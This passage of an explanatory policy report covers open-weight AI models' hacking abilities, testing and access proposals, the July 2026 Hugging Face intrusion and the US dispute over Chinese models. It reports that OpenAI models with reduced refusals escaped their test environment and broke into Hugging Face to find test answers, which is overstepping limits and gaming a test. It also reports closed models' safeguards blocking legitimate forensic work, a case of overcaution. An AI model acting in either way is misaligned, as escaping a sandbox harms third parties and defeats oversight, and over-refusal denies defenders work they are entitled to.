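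An open model had crossed part of that threshold by the end of August. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and published the weights about two weeks later. Fasano and colleagues found that it, too, was strong at building complete exploits by itself. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, the security company Irregular tested the model on 13 multistage attacks and reported that it completed three at least once and refused none. Irregular called this its strongest result for any open-weight model.

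It is less clear that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview overall. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's combined index of hacking tests. That would mean January or February, before Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete "The Last Ones". The first open model to complete it, Moonshot's Kimi K3, did so in July, in only one of ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

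So by December anyone could download a model with the kind of capability that had made Mythos Preview alarming in April, though it was probably less reliable. Barry estimated that open models would fully match Mythos Preview in October or November, but none of these tests covers newer open models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI had warned that its figures could not predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's unusually large jump. Open models have since repeated at least part of that jump, at roughly the expected time.

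Closed frontier models have become more capable in the meantime. On December 1, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run, with their safeguards switched off for the test. Defenders who can use such models are better off than they were in April. But the risk to a small water utility with old software and no security staff depends on what its attackers can now download, and the existence of a better model elsewhere does little to reduce it.

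### Testing instead of a ban

In a statement Anthropic published in late July, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants mandatory pre-release tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for hacking, biology and unintended behavior. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He wrote that whether open models are more dangerous should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". In June he had also asked for governments to be able to block dangerous models, much as they ground unsafe airplanes, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026).

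The same test would be harder for open models to pass than for closed ones. If a closed model could help someone build a weapon, its developer could still pass by showing that its safeguards hold. Testers of an open model would have to assume that someone will remove the safeguards, so the model would have to be safe without them. If failing the test could block a release, the weights of the most dangerous models would stay private unless methods like data filtering improved a great deal. Amodei mentions newer research on such methods, including some that Anthropic has worked on. Still, the effect is close to what open developers feared from SB 1047, and Anthropic would gain commercially from it, which is a good reason for someone other than the labs to set the threshold.

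Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety nonprofit outside the AI labs, reaches a similar view. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on hacking and biology tasks, and that it refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks it was given. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. Papadatos told TechCrunch that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", as The Next Web reported. He thinks open release helps attackers more than defenders because defenders adapt too slowly. A hospital, for example, cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

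### Krishnan's answer

Krishnan accepts that advanced models bring new risks. He told Law, disrupted that the administration thought the best way to handle them was "more technology, more innovation". He also argues that open weights help security directly, because defenders can inspect and adapt a model. As an example, he cites Hugging Face's use of a Chinese open model against an intrusion in July.

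There is good evidence that powerful models help defenders. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of trusted organizations through Project Glasswing, and those organizations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But they had a head start only because Anthropic kept the weights and chose who could use the model. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, attackers would have had the same tool on the same day. Glasswing therefore supports developing more technology and giving defenders access to it first.

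Staged access can still end in open release. Glenn proposes that a model begin as a restricted service, move to licensed copies after testing, and become freely downloadable once its successor arrives, provided it has not crossed set danger thresholds. This would give Krishnan most of what he wants from open models, a few months later. But it would also deliberately keep American open models behind the frontier, which is a problem for his goal of having them beat China's.

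More technology is a weaker answer to biological threats than to software flaws. A company can fix a software flaw within days of someone finding it. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly weaponize a pandemic virus with widely available materials, while building a defense would take years even in the best case. The laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt that models could do this in 2025, but if one ever can, defenders with a better model will still need time to produce and distribute vaccines.

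### What early sight can achieve

Krishnan also supports letting the government see models with advanced hacking abilities before the public does. He said the aim was to get access "maybe a few days before the people who wish us harm do". The early-access agreements he helped broker in May 2026 gave the government a 30-day review window, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*.

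President Trump made early government access to models a general policy on June 2, while Krishnan was still at the White House. His executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability and design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners, which the government helps choose. The order also sets up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, and directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools.

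Krishnan summarized the order from memory as a promise that the United States would "never have a regulatory body or a licensing regime for AI", but the text is more limited. Nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or approval, but the order makes no promise about other laws or later orders. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export law to demand a license for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. When Quinn asked whether the government might block a release, Krishnan called the question "theoretical and moot" because the labs and the government cooperate so well, but it was hardly theoretical after the June 12 license demand.

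Released weights cannot be recalled, so a review before release is the last chance to act on an open model. A 30-day review can give people time to fix known flaws and can lead a cautious developer to keep the weights private. If the developer publishes anyway, the review only delays the problem, and hospitals and utilities will still be installing fixes long after the 30 days end.

The government may also learn little from an early look at an open model. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, officials will usually have already seen the same capability in a closed model and had much longer than 30 days to prepare. The review matters most for an open model that reaches the frontier or does something no closed model has done. The order does not exclude such models, but The Next Web reported that the framework did not yet cover open models.

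Foreign developers are harder to include, because most of the leading open models are Chinese and Chinese companies have little reason to join a voluntary arrangement with American agencies. The agencies can sometimes test the models without the companies' help. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as an online service before it published the weights, and the British and American institutes released their first test results before the weights came out. The results gave defenders a warning, but the institutes had no power to stop the release.

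The other possibility is that Chinese companies become more careful themselves. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. That is somewhat encouraging for Amodei, who concedes that mandatory testing would have to include China to be effective. But Z.ai described three layers of protection for the model: screening risky requests, monitoring its work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals come with the downloaded weights, and users can remove them.

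## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and the dispute over banning Chinese models

Defenders can also use a model that rarely refuses. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts open-weight models for download, investigated a break-in. Safety filters on closed American models blocked the work, so its staff used an open Chinese model instead. Krishnan called the episode "a wonderful advertisement for open weight models". Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, the same day that Moonshot released Kimi K3. Within days, officials in Washington were arguing over whether to restrict Americans' use of Chinese models.

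### The intrusion

An autonomous AI agent broke into several of Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend and accessed a limited set of datasets and credentials, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site, and it did not yet know which AI model the agent used.

On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack, with their refusals deliberately reduced. The models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI has since deactivated the prototype.

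Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. To work out what the agent had done, staff had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried frontier models through commercial services, but the material was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Using AI, they finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

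### Krishnan's account

Krishnan told the story to *Law, disrupted* on July 28. He said that "all the leading closed models" had refused to help, that a Chinese open model "saved the day", and that he would have preferred an American open model.

Krishnan is mostly right about the refusals. Hugging Face confirms that safeguards blocked its requests, but it refers only to "the hosted models we first tried", which it does not name, so the word "all" is his own. He also concluded that some closed models have "way too aggressive refusal rates". Hugging Face was more careful, writing that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it passed its complaint to the providers.

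"Saved the day" overstates GLM-5.2's role. Hugging Face credits the model with the forensic analysis but does not say which model powered the monitoring system that caught the intruder. Reconstructing an intrusion quickly is valuable, because a company can't be confident that an intruder is gone until it knows what the intruder touched, but Hugging Face also had to close the original hole, rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials.

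Hugging Face does not report trying an American open-weight model and finding it inadequate. The Chinese origin of GLM-5.2 also did no visible harm. The model ran on Hugging Face's own machines, so neither the attack data nor the credentials in it left the company. Krishnan's preference for an American model makes more sense as a point about competition. Soni and Singh reported for Reuters on July 22 that the case had raised fears of American safeguards driving customers toward Chinese rivals.

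Krishnan also contrasted the unhelpful closed models with the helpful open one, but he did not mention that OpenAI had made the attacking models less likely to refuse requests during the test. Anyone can do the same to a downloaded model. The intrusion is also evidence for his critics, because it showed what a very capable model can do to a real company without its usual safeguards.

### Attackers, defenders and vetted access

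The lack of refusals that SaferAI had found in GLM-5.2 made the model useful to Hugging Face and would make it just as useful to a criminal.

An attack in South Korea that autumn is a counterexample to Krishnan's story. In late September and early October, someone breached several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model.

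Neither case shows what would have happened without open models. The attacker in South Korea might have found another tool, and Hugging Face might have worked through its log more slowly. More cases like these would not help much, because companies like to publicize a successful defence and attackers seldom announce which model they used.

A more practical objection to Krishnan is that Hugging Face needed permission to use a closed model for security work, which a company can grant without publishing the model's weights. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program is for this kind of customer, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to it after the intrusion. If Hugging Face had joined beforehand, its requests might have gone through.

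David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, drew a similar lesson, writing that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Looser limits on closed models would have helped Hugging Face, but also attackers who pose as defenders. *When guardrails go wrong*, an essay on the teaching site DeepLearning.AI, accepts refusals of clearly criminal requests but objects to refusals that get in the way of defence.

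Vetted access still has two weaknesses. First, a company has to arrange it before an attack, and the small organizations that most need help are the least likely to have done so. The software developer Willison thinks the incident is the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure. Second, the customer must send its evidence to an outside company, and in this case one of the obvious companies to ask was OpenAI, whose models had carried out the attack.

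Hugging Face therefore advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines. This need is the strongest defensive argument for openness, and vetted access to an online service does not meet it. But defenders need only a private copy, not a public release. Glenn's proposal to license copies to vetted organizations before general release would be enough, at least for organizations that had signed up in time.

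### Kimi K3 and the charge of copying

With 2.8 trillion parameters, Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model in the world. Moonshot claimed it performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then the most advanced widely available model, according to Gordon's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). The Information reported that Kimi K3 ranked above Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a coding leaderboard run by the testing company Arena. Moonshot planned to release the weights on July 27, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

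K3 was less surprising than the reaction suggested. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On Kimi K3* that its preliminary score on Epoch AI's general capability index was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. It scored well below the frontier in the British and American tests of its hacking ability.

On July 22 Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot of training K3 on an Anthropic model's answers. "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable", he wrote on X, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026).

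Kratsios wrote that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role in this open innovation ecosystem" and condemned only large-scale, covert distillation meant to steal American technology. That week Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions would be "on the table" for Chinese companies that crossed the line into theft. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) pointed out that this distinction could let the administration act against Chinese companies without broadly restricting open weights. The distinction is reasonable because the alleged wrong is in how Moonshot trained the model, and it would be the same if Moonshot had kept the weights private.

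China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but argued that the practice is widespread in both countries (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA named Moonshot and five other Chinese companies in an advisory on "industrial-scale" distillation (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*).

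The advisory gave the accusation more official support. But copying may explain only part of K3's quality. Mowshowitz thinks Moonshot would clearly have distilled Fable "even if it helped only a little". Arena's chief executive told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones.

### What officials considered

Officials had been looking for ways to discourage Chinese models for at least a year. According to anonymous sources in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the administration considered four measures in 2025:

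- The Commerce Department could add Chinese AI labs to its Entity List, a trade blacklist.
- Security agencies could publish a warning about the labs.
- An executive order could allow American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- Commerce could use its powers over supply chains against the models.

Officials who wanted to keep regulation from stifling innovation stopped all four. The idea returned before K3 appeared. On July 8, Cooper (2026) relayed a CNBC report that the government wanted to restrict companies' use of Chinese AI.

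In July, Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles spent weeks debating whether to intervene, according to a *New York Times* account summarized in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Their options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, the *Times* reported. A White House official called reports of a coming ban "baseless speculation", according to SmarterX.

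These measures would have had very different practical effects. Z.ai's placement on the Entity List, for example, did not stop Hugging Face from running GLM-5.2. Rules on cloud companies would probably matter more, because few businesses own enough hardware to run a model as large as K3.

None of the measures would do much about hacking. A criminal abroad who has downloaded the weights can ignore an American ban, while a company in Hugging Face's position would have to obey it. A ban makes more sense as protection against hidden flaws in Chinese models or dependence on Chinese suppliers, because those risks fall on lawful users.

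### The industry letter

On July 24, nearly 200 startups and other companies, including Y Combinator and the email provider Proton, urged President Trump not to ban Chinese open models (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). Harry Godfrey, who runs their association, told Bloomberg Television that a ban would be "an existential threat to hundreds of companies".

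Larger companies spoke up the same day in a letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, organized, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Its signatories argued that open systems make advanced AI "more accessible, adaptable and widely available", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). According to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*, 77 organizations backed the letter. Microsoft and Meta were among them, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed later. Anthropic did not sign, and Amodei published his call for mandatory testing three days later.

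Most of the big signatories stood to gain from open models. Nvidia sells chips to run them. Microsoft and Google sell access to the models through their cloud services, and Google also makes its own, called Gemma. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* reports that many of the letter's backers also wanted to curb the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic.

OpenAI's signature is harder to explain. The *Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. OpenAI told the paper that open and closed models both have a role. Its co-founder Greg Brockman told Axios he had not been involved in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models, though colleagues could have been. A company can also defend open weights in general and want limits on Chinese ones without contradicting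 itself, and a letter about American leadership is compatible with both positions.

Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the *Times* that the dispute was a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry", mostly about money. That seems right about the large companies on both sides. The startups also had money at stake, but their losses would be the harm caused by a ban. They had built products on cheap Chinese models and would have had to replace them with something that cost more or worked less well.

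### Sacks and Ball

Sacks called K3's results "concerning" on July 17 and used them to argue for less regulation at home. Two days later he accused the leading closed labs, which he called "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue", of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Krishnan has made the same argument about concentrated power, but much less bluntly. A ban on Chinese models would leave American open models legal, but Axios judged those alternatives "limited at best", so the closed labs would be free of much of their open-source competition for a while, as Sacks feared.

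Dean Ball had drafted much of the AI Action Plan and was now head of strategic foresight at OpenAI. According to it-daily's *OpenAI Executive Demands Barriers for Chinese Model Kimi K3*, he criticized K3's release and called for regulation of such models, but Sacks rejected that call.

The Stack's *Concerns grow that the US might actually "ban" open AI* quotes an OpenAI executive, apparently Ball, as writing that the government need only have its agencies issue "soft law that creates FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt). The remark may have been recommending this approach or just observing how easily officials could avoid a formal ban, but either way it predicted the autumn's events well. Ball could take this position without abandoning the Plan, which promoted American open models and called for scrutiny of Chinese ones.

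### Where Krishnan stood

The best evidence that Krishnan opposed a ban is indirect. Axios described how officials stopped the 2025 proposals, then named him among the "key voices" who had since left and reported that security hawks had grown louder. This clearly implies that he had sided with those resisting restrictions. But Axios relied on anonymous sources, did not quote him, and did not say which of the four proposals he had opposed.

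Krishnan neither supported nor opposed a ban when he spoke to Quinn on July 28, at the height of the dispute. K3 came up by name, and he praised the Chinese models but said he hoped American ones would soon take their place.

Krishnan's general views could support either side of the dispute. He wants the world to use American technology, and a ban might serve that goal by reserving the home market for American developers. But he also defends open models because they give companies control and lower their costs, and a ban would take away the best ones available. His dislike of red tape is another reason to oppose a ban. He probably did oppose restrictions while in office, but his hopes for American open models are not a statement against banning Chinese ones.

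### From a ban to discouragement

After the industry protested, the administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive, the *Times* reported. In early August the White House left open models out of its voluntary testing framework (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, 2026). That month the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said he wanted American open-source AI to become a leading choice around the world (Nextgov, *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*, 2026). Limits on Chinese models remained under separate negotiation.

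The first firm restriction applied only to the government. In October the Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, along with other companies' products developed using DeepSeek, according to the Associated Press' *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026). *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reported that the government's stated concerns included servers in China and Chinese access to sensitive data. Those are good reasons to avoid DeepSeek's own app, but weaker reasons to avoid a copy of its model running on American machines. The order seems to cover such a copy too if it is part of another company's product.

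On November 18 Reuters reported that the Treasury and Kratsios's office had discussed making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The aim was to discourage the practice without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, according to three people quoted in AsiaOne's version of the story, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. Officials had still taken no punitive action against the Chinese developers.

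Disclosure would make it easier to measure how widely Americans use downloaded models. But customers would learn little about risk from a label that names only the country of origin. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, told Reuters that it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American providers. Thomson Reuters, the news agency's owner, said it had substantially retrained Qwen and ran it entirely on its own infrastructure. Both companies would presumably have to post much the same notice as one that sent its customers' data to a server in China.

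Two days after the Reuters story, the House committees published the results of their seven-month investigation. The chairmen compared Chinese models to the Huawei equipment that small American carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later set up a $5 billion program to replace that equipment. The chairmen also warned that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such a restriction could leave Americans without the next version, though they would keep the weights they already have.

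The committees found that the United States lacks an open-weight model that can compete on price and performance, and the first heading in their recommendations is "Build the American Alternative." Krishnan had asked for the same thing in July. In October, the three most used models on OpenRouter were still Chinese.
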